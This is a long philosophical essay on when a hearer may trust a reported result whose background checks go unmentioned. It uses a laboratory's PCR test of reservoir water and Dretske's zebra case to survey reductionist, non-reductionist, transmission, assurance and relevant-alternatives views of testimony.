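# Trusting a reported result when the source does not say what it checked

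## The problem of believing a result without knowing what was checked

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies when a person may believe something because someone else said it. Its standard examples are simple, such as a friend saying who won last night's game or a stranger giving directions to a hotel. Laboratory results, medical diagnoses and news reports are also testimony, but whether they are true depends on checks that the report often does not describe and that most readers could not list.

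Suppose a laboratory tests water from a reservoir and reports a disease-causing microbe. It used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. PCR copies that stretch wherever it comes from, so if the test's chemicals or kit parts already carried traces of the microbe's DNA, clean water would give the same result. Laboratories guard against this by running a blank, a sample known to contain none of the microbe, through the same procedure. The laboratory does not say in its report whether it ran one. The water manager believes the result without knowing what the laboratory checked.

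In *Contamination of Qiagen DNA Extraction Kits with Legionella DNA* (2003), Evans, Murdoch and colleagues describe testing clinical samples for Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and frequently getting positive signals from their negative controls, or blanks, which should read negative. The kits they used to extract DNA were contaminated with Legionella DNA, as another group had recently reported. A blank added after extraction can miss this problem. Primerdesign, a company that sells PCR kits, tells users to include a reaction in every run with clean water in place of the sample's genetic material. A negative result indicates that the reagents did not become contaminated while the user set up the run. But this water has never passed through an extraction kit, so it could read negative even if the laboratory's extraction kits were contaminated. If the report mentioned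 a blank, the manager would still need to find out at which stage it was added.

### Testimony, justification and defeaters

In this literature, "testimony" covers everyday telling as well as statements in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word whenever one person tells another something. A working definition is telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, so that they may believe it on one's word. Here the laboratory gives the testimony and the manager receives it. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. C. A. J. Coady's requires, among other things, that the statement be evidence for what it states and that the speaker be competent to state it truly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records an objection: someone known for talking nonsense on a subject still seems to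 testify when he talks about it, even though his word is evidence of nothing. The broad definition also suits the manager's case better, because she has to decide whether to believe the report before she knows whether the laboratory was competent.

An error possibility is a way the reported result could be false even though the source's evidence looks as it does. When a laboratory reports detecting a pathogen, contaminated reagents are an error possibility because they produce the same reading as a real pathogen. A dead detector is not, because it would have shown nothing. A background check is a step by which the source rules out an error possibility, whether or not the report mentions it. If a technician ran a suitable blank and it read negative, the laboratory made a background check against contaminated reagents, even though it didn't report the blank.

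Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, but it doesn't guarantee that the belief is true. If the laboratory has served the town well for years, the manager's belief may be reasonable even though the reservoir is clean this time. She might also have been right without any justification, if she had thrown the report away and guessed. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the standard analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something when she believes it, has good reasons to believe it, and it is true. Hardwig adds that knowing plausibly takes better or more complete reasons than rational belief does.

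A belief can be reasonable and true without being knowledge. Suppose the reading came entirely from contaminated reagents, but the reservoir happened to hold the pathogen too. The manager's belief would then be both, but it is hard to say that she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred when he tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma seems to know where Barney was only in the first version, although her own thinking is the same in both. Likewise, whether the manager knows that her reservoir holds a pathogen depends partly on what happened during a laboratory test she did not see.

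A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If the manager reads that the manufacturer has recalled a batch of the reagents, she has less reason to believe the report, although the recall is not evidence that the water is clean. If another laboratory tests the same water and finds no contamination, she has a defeater that is direct evidence against the result. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the laboratory shows that it used a different batch, the recall no longer weakens her justification.

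### Two answers to why a hearer may believe a speaker

Speakers can lie, make mistakes and express themselves badly, so a hearer needs some reason to take their word. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this general difficulty the Vulnerability problem. The two classic answers date from the eighteenth century.

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume held that trust in testimony rests on experience alone. People have found that reports usually match the facts, and they infer that the next report probably will too. The strength of this inference depends on the record behind it. It is weaker when the witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or hesitate or insist too strongly. It is also weaker when the reported event is unusual, because the hearer must weigh her experience that such events are rare against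 her experience that witnesses are truthful. A manager who followed Hume would want to know how often this laboratory's results had held up, whether it profits from positive findings, and how often reservoirs like hers have carried the pathogen.

Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces the justification that testimony gives to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on this view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, these reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no unanswered reason to doubt it. Most of the difficulty comes from the second condition. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Coady and others object that nobody has personally confirmed enough of history, medicine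 or biology to have such reasons, and that anyone who checks Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, will end in a circle or never finish. Testimony may also be too varied for a single estimate of its reliability, since people report their own taste in music far more reliably than politics.

Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Such reasons are easy to get when a friend says he has a new puppy, because the hearer can go and see it, and after a few such checks the friend has a track record. The water manager has very little evidence of this kind. She cannot see the pathogen, and her reasons for trusting the laboratory, such as its accreditation, a colleague's good opinion or a second laboratory's agreement, are mostly further testimony. Some local reductionists, such as Tim Kenyon, reply that a hearer can learn a good deal from the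 circumstances of an exchange even when she knows almost nothing about the speaker. The manager could cite as a reason that laboratories lose customers when they issue false alarms, though she probably learned this from other people too.

Thomas Reid took the other side in 1764, in a work that *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints. He argued that people naturally tend to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them, and he called the second tendency the principle of credulity. His best argument is that if trust in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would grow with them, but small children believe without limit and learn suspicion later. Reid also thought that if people had to find reasons before believing what they hear, most could not find them for a thousandth of it, and children could learn nothing.

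This is persuasive as psychology. Modern non-reductionists go further and say that what people naturally do is also reasonable. They hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says unless she has an undefeated defeater. Many of them compare testimony to perception. A person may believe there is a chair in the room without first proving that her eyesight is reliable, and they see no reason to hold testimony to a stricter rule. Tyler Burge has defended a default entitlement of this kind on grounds that do not depend on experience.

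Critics say that non-reductionism, the view that we may believe what we are told unless we have reason to doubt it, licenses gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which seems to record that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt it, but she also has no reason to suppose that the aliens use English words as we do or that they are not joking. Lackey concludes that she should not believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply by analogy. Someone who wakes in a strange place and looks through what seems to be a window has no evidence that it is not a screen, and if she may still believe her eyes, the reader may believe the notebook. This reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that she may believe her eyes. Other non-reductionists concede that the hearer must stay alert for signs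 of untrustworthiness, as Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, had already insisted. The remaining disagreement between the two sides may be largely about labels.

Reid's argument has a more specific gap in the reservoir case, because it does not cover honest mistakes. He describes a propensity to speak sincerely, and the exceptions he considers are lies and equivocations. The staff of a laboratory with contaminated reagents can sincerely report a wrong result. Hume's account does cover honest mistakes, because it bases trust on the observed match between reports and facts, but it helps only with kinds of report that someone has been able to compare with the facts.

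Hybrid views set conditions for both the hearer and the speaker. Lackey's requires the hearer to have at least enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and it requires the speaker to be reliable. The manager's modest reasons could then be enough, provided that the laboratory does its work properly.

### The hearer's reasons and the source's work

The manager's position is close to that of the layperson in Hardwig's account of experts and laypeople. The layperson believes something because she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. She has not done the inquiry herself, and she may be unable to do it, or to judge or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig still counts her belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture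 learned more.

On this account, the layperson has evidence about the expert, namely that he "has conducted the inquiry necessary" to have evidence of his own. Hardwig denies that her reasons are evidence for the result at all, because learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the result. This is doubtful, since a positive report from a good laboratory surely makes the pathogen more likely given what the manager knows. But Hardwig concedes that the disagreement depends on the meaning of "evidence", and most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. If the laboratory's evidence is worthless, the manager may still be reasonable in believing the report, as he grants, but her belief then has no connection to what is in the water.

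The unstated checks are part of "the inquiry necessary", which for the reservoir includes ruling out contaminated reagents. The manager's reasons concern the laboratory's general record, accreditation and staff. But the support for this result depends on what someone did with this sample on a particular day, and a laboratory with an excellent record can skip a blank when it is busy. Under reductionism, she should look to the record, from which she can learn how often the laboratory is right but not whether it ran a blank this time. Under non-reductionism, she may believe the result unless she has a defeater, but the theory doesn't settle whether a report that doesn't mention a blank gives her one or is just brief.

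Sometimes nobody inside the source could describe the checks either. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The collaboration measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. The paper mentions some checks. For instance, the physicists threw out decays that could have come from photons or strange particles, and 37 events survived all the cuts. It refers readers to an earlier article for further details of the apparatus. Yet Hardwig writes that many authors of such a paper will not know how a given number in it came about. A water laboratory is smaller, but one employee may collect the bottle, another run the test and another sign the report.

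According to Hardwig, in cases like this either a person can know a result vicariously, without possessing the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a way that the kind of trust Hardwig described could ground both justified belief and knowledge.

### The hearer's decisions

The reservoir manager first has to decide which errors matter. Reagents can carry DNA, two bottles can be swapped, and an employee could in principle have forged the reading. No laboratory rules out every error, so she needs some idea of which ones a competent laboratory must rule out before its result counts. Then she can consider whether this laboratory did so. She needs evidence specific to each error, because proof that the staff label bottles carefully is little evidence that their reagents are clean.

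She then has to work out why the report doesn't mention a blank. Blanks may be so routine that nobody bothers to mention them, or nobody may have run one. Which is more likely depends on what laboratories of this kind usually write down. All of this affects how far she should believe the report. She may be sure enough to order a second test but not sure enough to close the reservoir.

She needs to ask the laboratory what it checked only if an answer could change what she does. If one could, a telephone call is far less disruptive than shutting off a town's water, although she will also have to judge whether to believe the laboratory's answer.

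## How a source's unstated checks can justify a hearer's belief

### The keeper's word about the zebra

The water manager has reasons to trust the laboratory, but the support for its result comes from work she did not see. Philosophers disagree about how that work can justify her belief. Their disagreement is easier to follow in a case with one possible error and one check. In *Epistemic Operators*, Dretske (1970) describes a father who takes his son to the zoo, sees some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells the boy they are zebras. Most people would say that he knows this. If the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has painted to look like zebras, but the father has done nothing to rule out painted mules. He has not asked the zoo authorities or looked closely enough to detect a fraud. A painted mule would look the same from where he stands, so the stripes are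 no evidence against one.

Suppose a zookeeper brushes an animal every morning and would have found paint on the brush if it were a painted mule. She tells a visitor that the animal is a zebra but doesn't mention the brushing. The visitor couldn't tell a zebra from a painted mule by sight, and she believes the keeper. The visitor now seems to know that the animal is a zebra. It is less clear whether she also knows that it is not a painted mule, since nobody has mentioned mules or paint to her.

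She could try to work it out. Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, quotes Matthew Jope's principle of Intuitive Closure. According to this principle, if a person knows one thing, competently deduces a second from it, and believes the second because of the deduction while still knowing the first, then she knows the second too. The visitor knows that the animal is a zebra and can deduce that it isn't a mule, painted or not. If the principle is true, she then knows that it isn't a painted mule.

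Dretske rejects principles like this. He thinks the father knows that the animals are zebras but does not know that they are not disguised mules. He argues partly by analogy with explanation. A man's pink walls clash with his green couch, so he paints the walls a matching green. The clash explains why he painted them green, but not why he didn't paint them white and shine green light on them, which would have served the same purpose. Dretske thinks a person may likewise know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it, though he admits that analogy is a weak form of argument. Jonathan Vogel finds Dretske's verdict implausible. He thinks that, in the case as Dretske describes it, anyone who knows that the animals are zebras also knows that they are not disguised mules.

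Others try to explain how the father can know without having checked. Stine (1976) says she knows the striped animal at the zoo is a zebra, although she has no particular evidence against its being a painted mule. Goldman (1976) holds that to know something is to be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. These are the possibilities of error that must be ruled out, and they need not include every logical possibility. If painted mules are not a relevant alternative at an ordinary zoo, the father can know that he is looking at zebras.

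The keeper's word improves the visitor's position even by Dretske's standard. He points out that in normal conditions a wall would not look green unless it was green, but a white wall under a green light would look green too. The father has the same difficulty, because a painted mule would look like a zebra to him. But the keeper would not have called a painted mule a zebra, because she would have seen the paint when she brushed the animal. The visitor's belief therefore depends on there being no painted mule, through a check the visitor has never heard of. A philosopher who rejects Intuitive Closure could still allow that the visitor knows there is no painted mule in the pen.

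A hearer who accepts a result can reject any possibility in which the result is false, but she cannot infer from the result that the source made any particular check. In Dretske's general form of the deduction, if something is A, and nothing can be both A and B, then it is not both B and Q, whatever Q may be. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a painted mule, but it may still have paint on it, since someone may have touched up a faded zebra. Similarly, if the reservoir holds the pathogen, then it is false that the water is clean and the reagents are contaminated, but the reagents may still be contaminated. If the visitor reads in a newspaper that this zoo has been painting mules, she can't settle her doubt by repeating the deduction, and needs to hear that someone checked the animal for paint.

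### How the keeper's knowledge reaches the visitor

Greco (2015) observes in *What is Transmission?* that almost everyone believes testimony can transmit knowledge. Some mean only that a hearer sometimes comes to know something because a speaker who knows it says it. People disagree about how this happens.

On the transmission account, a hearer can come to know something because the speaker knows it. Suppose a zookeeper brushes an animal, finds no paint, comes to know that it is a zebra, and tells a visitor so. If the visitor understands her, believes it on her word and has no undefeated defeater, the visitor knows it too. The brushing helps make the keeper's belief knowledge, but she doesn't need to mention it for the visitor to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the account into two claims. The first is that these conditions are enough for the hearer to know. The second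 is that a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Defenders of the second claim often compare testimony with memory, since a person can know something by remembering it only if she knew it earlier.

Graham's *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) collects statements of this second claim. Tyler Burge holds in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a hearer who depends on someone's word for her knowledge also depends on that person having knowledge. Michael Welbourne requires that the speaker "have knowledge to communicate". Robert Audi writes that he cannot give anyone testimonial knowledge of something he does not know himself.

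Burge also argues that the visitor may accept the keeper's statement in the first place. She hears something that she can understand and that the speaker presents as true. Producing such a statement takes rational abilities, so on the face of it the statement comes from a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth. She may therefore take the statement at face value unless she has grounds for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Burge seems to skip a step, because a rational source may not be working properly. A clear laboratory report shows that a competent person wrote it, but a laboratory with contaminated reagents could issue an equally clear report. Burge might answer that hearers may ignore the possibility of malfunction. But his argument would apply equally well in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and it is hard to believe that people there could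 justifiably take each other's statements at face value.

If a hearer can acquire a speaker's knowledge, perhaps she also acquires the evidence behind it. On this view, called the inheritance view, whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief also justifies the hearer's. In an example from David Owens, someone proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, and the friend's belief then rests on a proof he has not seen. Inheritance would be the most direct way for an unstated check to justify a belief, since the hearer's belief would rest on the check itself.

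The inheritance view, however, has trouble with cases in which a hearer relies on two speakers. Suppose one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone robbed a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells the same hearer only that there was exactly one thief. The hearer seems justified in believing this. Yet if she inherited both bodies of evidence, she would have a strong case against Steph and a strong case against Seth, which together do not support the claim that there was only one thief. Her justification seems to come from the agreement between two competent detectives, and she would lose it if she read their files.

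The claim that a speaker's knowledge is enough for a hearer to learn from what they say has its own counterexamples. Graham adapts one from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A father knows that his son, who has serious health problems, is fine today, and tells the boy's grandmother, who is in hospital. But he would have told her the same thing if the boy had been ill, to avoid upsetting her. She does not learn from him that her grandson is fine, although he knows it.

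A laboratory can be like this father. Suppose a technician runs a blank, sees that it is negative and knows that the result is sound, but his supervisor would have sent out the same report whatever the blank had shown. The background check then made no difference to what the hearer reads. A check is useful to her only if it can stop a false report.

### Teachers who do not believe their lessons

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the transmission account challenges its claim that the speaker must know what she reports. In her example, Stella is a creationist who teaches fourth-grade biology. She has read the textbooks on evolution, and she teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because the school requires it. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils believe it because she says so, and Lackey holds that they know it.

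Stella has not checked anything either. Some people found and studied the fossils, others wrote the textbooks, and the school board chose the lesson. They did all the background checks, so her disbelief does no harm as long as she passes the lesson on faithfully. The same is true of much ordinary testimony. The clerk who sends the water manager her result may have no opinion about it, or may privately think the technicians incompetent, and the manager can still learn from his message. If she wanted to know which errors had been ruled out, she would need to ask the technicians rather than the clerk.

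Audi replies that it is highly doubtful that the pupils know, because they are taking the word of someone who would deceive them if keeping her job required it. Stella would indeed teach whatever the board prescribed, but whether this makes her lessons unreliable depends on the board. If the board prescribes only what biologists have established, her obedience keeps the lessons true. Another reply is that the board is the real testifier and Stella only passes on its testimony. This preserves the transmission account with little revision, because many of its defenders already allow the knowledge to lie with someone earlier in the chain.

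Graham's own version of the case blocks this reply. His teacher is also a creationist, but she has become nearly an expert on fossils to teach well. On a field trip she finds a fossil that proves ancient humans once lived in the area, something no one knew before. She tells her pupils so without believing it. No school board or textbook backs her statement, and nobody in the chain knows that it is true. But she has examined the evidence herself and would not have made the statement unless it were true, and Graham concludes that the children learn it from her.

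Defenders of the transmission account, including Audi and Elizabeth Fricker, answer that such hearers gain knowledge, but not testimonial knowledge. A hearer can treat a statement like a thermometer reading and infer the truth from what she knows about the speaker. Graham accepts the distinction but denies that it fits the children, who respond to this teacher exactly as they would to one who believed what she said. He seems right, since the children know nothing special about how her statements match the facts. Joachim Horvath considers a weaker requirement, that the first person in a chain of testimony must have access to some source of knowledge besides testimony. The fossil teacher meets it because she can see the fossil, but Horvath thinks that even this requirement has exceptions.

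If the speaker need not believe what she says, perhaps only the reliability of her statement matters. On the reliable-assertion account, which Graham credits mainly to Lackey, a true belief based on testimony is knowledge if and only if the speaker's statement is a reliable indicator of the truth. Both teachers' statements meet this condition, but the statement by the father at the hospital does not.

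Graham thinks this still leaves something out. In another of Lackey's cases, Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and would not give him directions unless they were correct. But everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar, and Pierre could easily have asked one of them. Graham concludes that Pierre does not know where the tower is. On his preferred account, a hearer knows only if she would not easily have gone wrong by forming beliefs in the way she did. So even if her source made the right checks, that may not be enough if she could just as easily have asked a source that made none.

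### The source's reliability and the source's promise

Hardwig separates the layperson's reasons for trusting an expert from the expert's reasons for the result. Sanford Goldberg argues that the expert's reasons, or at least the thinking behind them, count towards the hearer's own justification.

In Goldberg's argument, Fred tells his friend Wilma that Barney was at the conference, and Wilma knows this only if Fred knew it when he told her. Suppose that justification turns a true belief into knowledge unless the belief is true by accident, as in what philosophers call Gettier cases. Then Wilma must be better justified when Fred knows, and the difference must lie in Fred's thinking, since hers is the same either way. Goldberg concludes that the process that justifies a hearer's belief begins in the speaker and ends in the hearer. On this view, the keeper's brushing is part of the process that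 produces the visitor's belief, and it makes that process more reliable whether or not the visitor knows of it. Goldberg extends the idea to small children, who cannot weigh evidence against what they hear. Their parents do this for them by shielding them from bad testimony, and he counts this as part of what makes the children's beliefs knowledge.

The argument about Wilma has a gap. When Fred makes up his story about Barney being at the conference, it is only luck that Barney was in fact there, and this looks like the kind of accident that the argument sets aside. An opponent can say that Wilma is equally justified in both versions, and that in this one her belief is true only by accident. The story is good evidence that her knowledge depends on Fred, but much weaker evidence that her justification does.

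Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman hold an assurance view of testimony, which Nickel describes in *Assurance views of testimony*. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, much as she would in making a promise. This gives the hearer a right to pass challenges back to her. Suppose a zookeeper tells a visitor that an animal is a zebra, and the visitor's friend doubts it. The visitor doesn't have to find proof herself. She can say that the keeper told her, and the keeper then has to give her reasons. Krista Lawlor's related account treats the assurance as a guarantee against reasonable alternatives.

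On Moran and Hinchman's view, the keeper gives the visitor a reason to believe her by inviting the visitor's trust. They deny that an assurance is evidence. Fingerprints in an ice cream shop are evidence that someone was there even if she left them by accident, but a speaker can only give an assurance intentionally.

Hinchman adds that the speaker undertakes to meet the hearer's needs as well as her own. Nickel illustrates this with Henrik, who wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. If he could read Serena's mind and saw that she thought they were safe, he might still hesitate, since he may have had food poisoning recently and want better evidence than she does. If she tells him they are safe, she can take his need for better evidence into account. On this view, a laboratory in the reservoir case that knows the town may lose its water takes on responsibility for the checks that decision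 requires, even if it would need fewer for its own records.

A speaker who guarantees a result may still be lying, careless or incompetent, as Nickel says, so the guarantee does not make the result true. Lackey pushes the objection further with a case in which Evelyn overhears one friend tell another that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn is as good a judge of testimony as the intended hearer and knows just as much about the speaker. The speaker has assured her of nothing, yet it is hard to see why her belief should be any less justified than the intended hearer's.

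A defender of the assurance view could point out that speakers who expect challenges will take more care over what they say. That gives a hearer a better reason to believe them, but it is ordinary evidence about the speaker, the kind Fricker asks hearers to look for. Goldberg notes that hearers can have the right to pass challenges back and still have a duty to choose their sources well, as clients have to choose their lawyers well. The assurance view explains who must answer for a missing check, but the hearer still needs some reason to think the check was made.

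### The careful laboratory and the careless one

Suppose two towns each send a water sample to a different laboratory. Both towns' managers receive identically worded reports that their reservoirs contain the pathogen. Both laboratories are accredited and, as far as either manager can find out, have equally good records. The first laboratory ran a blank through the whole procedure, and it read negative. The second was busy and ran none. Both reservoirs do contain the pathogen.

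Internalists about justification, who hold that it depends only on what the hearer has to go on, say that the two managers are equally justified. The reductionist positions in *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Pritchard 2004) imply the same, because they tie justification to the grounds that a hearer can offer for her belief, and both managers would offer the same grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from David Barnett, with one hearer and two speakers. Rebecca, who is reliable, reports heavy traffic on one motorway, and Umar, who is not, reports that another is clear. The hearer has no reason to trust one more than the other, so it would be very odd if she were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar.

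Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts outside the hearer's view, so they can say that only the first manager's belief is justified, because it comes from a process that would have caught contaminated reagents. The inheritance view leads to a similar verdict, since the first manager inherits the evidence of a negative blank and the second has none to inherit. But the externalist verdict depends on how one describes the careless laboratory. If its reagents are almost always clean, its reports may be almost always right, even without blanks. That general record could make it reliable enough to justify the second manager's belief, although it was not reliable at all if judged by its ability to detect contamination on the day. An externalist has to choose between these descriptions before giving a verdict.

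Graham (2005), in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, uses a thought experiment to explain what divides the two sides. A demon deceives someone about everything around her, so her beliefs are false, but she reasons as well as anyone could. Some people think her beliefs are still justified, probably because they think a justified belief is one that aims at the truth in the proper way. Others say her beliefs are unjustified because they are not likely to be true. Graham compares this with the disagreement in ethics over whether good consequences make an act right. The second manager is in a milder version of the demon's world, where only one thing is not as it seems. People who sympathise with the demon's victim will probably call the second manager justified too, and further facts about blanks and reagents are unlikely to change their minds.

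One proposal for ending the dispute is that the two sides are judging different things. The internalist is judging the manager, and the externalist is judging the connection between her belief and the water. A town council asking whether the second manager acted reasonably in believing the report needs to consider what she could have known, while an inspector deciding which of the two results to repeat should look at what the laboratories did. Audi already makes roughly this division. He holds that a hearer's justification depends on her own reasons, but that she can gain knowledge only from a speaker who knows.

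This settles much of the dispute, but probably not all of it. An internalist could accept Goldberg's claim that the first manager's belief has a better connection to the water. But Goldberg also says that this connection is part of her justification, and the internalist denies that. Justification here means what helps turn a true belief into knowledge.

If justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, the internalist is right that both managers are justified. Only the first manager's result was backed by a negative blank, so she would not have held her belief if contaminated reagents had been producing the signal. Her belief may still not amount to knowledge. If she picked her laboratory at random from a list on which most are careless, she is in Pierre's position, and on Graham's safe-basis account she does not know that her reservoir contains the pathogen.

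The unstated checks support the second manager's belief less directly. It is reasonable to believe a report that mentions no blank largely because laboratories usually run blanks, so her belief is reasonable partly because other laboratories ran blanks on other people's samples. If enough laboratories stopped running them, and this became known, she would lose her reasons for believing the report even if her own laboratory changed nothing.

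### What the hearer may tell others

A hearer often has to pass a result on. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient Derek has had severe abdominal pain for a couple of weeks. Matilda orders an ultrasound and an MRI scan, but the results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Relying only on Nancy's word, Matilda then correctly tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

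According to Lackey, the oncologist Matilda knows that her patient Derek has cancer, because her belief is true and she has good reason to trust a source who is in fact reliable. But Lackey denies that Matilda is in a position to assert the diagnosis to Derek. An oncologist who gives a diagnosis should have looked at the test results and be able to say why she favours this condition over others. If Derek asks how large the tumour is, Matilda can say only that someone told her he has cancer, and Lackey thinks he would be entitled to feel cheated. Lackey concludes that knowing something does not always give a person the right to assert it.

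Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, agrees that Matilda should not assert the diagnosis but replies that she doesn't know it either. Cancers differ in stage, type and how far they may spread, and he thinks Nancy's brief message gives Matilda at best a vague understanding that something like pancreatic cancer is present. She cannot infer what a doctor with knowledge could, such as whether Derek needs surgery. Anderson also appeals to accounts on which a person knows something only if she deserves credit for getting it right, and here the credit belongs to Nancy. He thinks Matilda would lack knowledge even if she only mentioned the case to her husband over dinner, an assertion Lackey finds nothing wrong with.

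Anderson shows that there is much Matilda does not know about Derek's cancer, but it doesn't follow that she doesn't know he has it. A passenger can know from an announcement that her train is not running without knowing why, or when the next one leaves. The argument from credit also seems to rule out too much knowledge. If it were sound, the visitor at the zoo would not know that she was looking at a zebra, because she used no skill in telling zebras from mules, and hardly anyone would know anything from an expert. Anderson could reply that oncologists need better evidence than zoo visitors. But that is close to Lackey's view, and it is more convincing as a rule about what oncologists may tell their patients than about what oncologists know.

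Matilda can properly say that a student has reviewed the scans and diagnosed pancreatic cancer, and that she has not yet seen them herself. Derek then knows whose judgement he is relying on and what he still needs to ask. The zoo visitor can simply tell her child that the animal is a zebra, because the child will not assume she has examined it, whereas a patient does assume that his doctor has examined the evidence. So what a hearer may assert without access to the checks depends on what her listeners will assume she has checked.

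The water manager can tell the mayor that the laboratory reports a pathogen in the reservoir. If she says that the water company has confirmed the result, he will reasonably assume that the company ran its own test, and he may count the laboratory's one result as two independent results.

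## Deciding which errors the source must have ruled out

### Enough evidence and all the evidence

A woman says there is a goldfinch on her garden fence, and when a friend asks how she knows, she mentions its red head. J. L. Austin discusses exchanges like this in *Other Minds* (1946). He holds that anyone who calls the evidence insufficient must have a more or less definite gap in mind, for example that woodpeckers have red heads too. If the woman can also point to the markings around the bird's eye, she has enough evidence, although a stuffed goldfinch would have the same markings. For Austin, evidence is enough when it leaves no room for a competing description, within reason and for present purposes, even if someone could still invent an objection.

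An objection to a laboratory's result is likewise stronger when it names a particular error that can be checked. Someone who says only that PCR can go wrong has not yet given the water manager much reason to doubt the report. Someone who says that extraction kits can carry Legionella DNA has given a better reason, because a suitable blank could show whether that error occurred.

Later philosophers, including Goldman, developed this thought into the relevant-alternatives approach, but they disagree about what makes an alternative relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), Dretske thinks relevance depends on the possibilities that actually exist in the person's surroundings, while Goldman thinks it depends on her psychological and conversational setting. Suppose a supplier has shipped contaminated kits to half its customers and nobody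 has noticed. If relevance depends on the surroundings, every one of those customers already has to rule out contamination, but if it depends only on what people think and talk about, none of them has to until the news gets out. John Pollock suggested that whether people know something is affected by what society expects them to be aware of. If so, a laboratory that overlooked a recall notice would have to rule out contamination even if nobody there had thought of it.

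### What people may properly ignore

In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), David Lewis says that a person knows something if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false. This definition is less strict than it looks, because "every" usually covers only a limited range. Someone at a party who says that every glass is empty is not talking about the glasses in other people's houses. Lewis argues that "every possibility" likewise leaves out the possibilities that the people talking are properly ignoring.

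He gives several rules for what they may ignore. They may never ignore a possibility that is actually the case, so if the reagents were contaminated, they must consider contamination even if nobody suspected it. They may not ignore a possibility that the person in question believes, or ought to believe. When a mistake would be disastrous, even a slight degree of belief can mean that they have to consider a possibility. They also have to consider any possibility that strikingly resembles one they already have to consider. A laboratory that has to worry about contaminated extraction kits should probably worry about contaminated enzymes as well.

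Other rules let people ignore certain possibilities unless there is a special reason not to. People may usually ignore the possibility that perception, memory or testimony has misled them, that a sample is unrepresentative, or that the best explanation of their evidence is false. They may also ignore possibilities that everyone around them is known to ignore. The water manager can therefore start by ignoring the possibility that the laboratory's report is wrong, but she can no longer do so if she learns of a recall.

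Lewis is a contextualist, so he holds that what it takes for the words "she knows" to be true depends on the speaker's situation. Two technicians chatting over lunch may truly say that their laboratory knows the reservoir contains a pathogen. The manager and the mayor, who are deciding whether to close the reservoir, may truly say that the laboratory does not know this, even if they have the same evidence in mind as the technicians.

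Lewis's Rule of Attention causes trouble for a hearer, because it says that people cannot properly ignore a possibility once they are paying attention to it. Suppose the mayor asks whether a saboteur could have switched the bottles. Unless the laboratory has evidence against sabotage, neither he nor the manager can now truly say that the laboratory knows the result. Lewis accepts this consequence, which is why he calls knowledge elusive. But it would let anyone who dislikes a result undermine the laboratory's claim to know it by thinking up possible errors, and a hearer who studies how PCR fails could seldom truly say that a laboratory knows its result.

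Michael Blome-Tillmann proposes replacing the rule with one about what speakers take for granted. If the mayor mentions sabotage but he and the manager still assume there was none, they may ignore it. This is closer to how sensible people behave, but it gives the manager little help in deciding what she should assume. Two officials who have never heard of kit contamination might assume that the kits were clean. If the kits were in fact clean, the proposed rule gives the officials no reason to expect a blank.

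### Lawlor's reasonable person

Krista Lawlor's standard depends less on what people happen to have in mind. In *Précis of Assurance*, Lawlor (2015) starts by asking what people are trying to do when they claim to know something. Like Moran and Hinchman, she uses a comparison with promising, which she takes from Austin, but she applies it to claims to know. These claims do more than say that something is so, and she calls this further act assuring.

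On Lawlor's account, a speaker who merely asserts something vouches for its truth and needs reasons for it, while a speaker who gives an assurance needs conclusive reasons. An assurance lets the hearer set aside all her worries about how the claim might be false. Lawlor calls this an exclusionary reason, meaning one that lets the hearer stop weighing considerations rather than just adding weight to one side.

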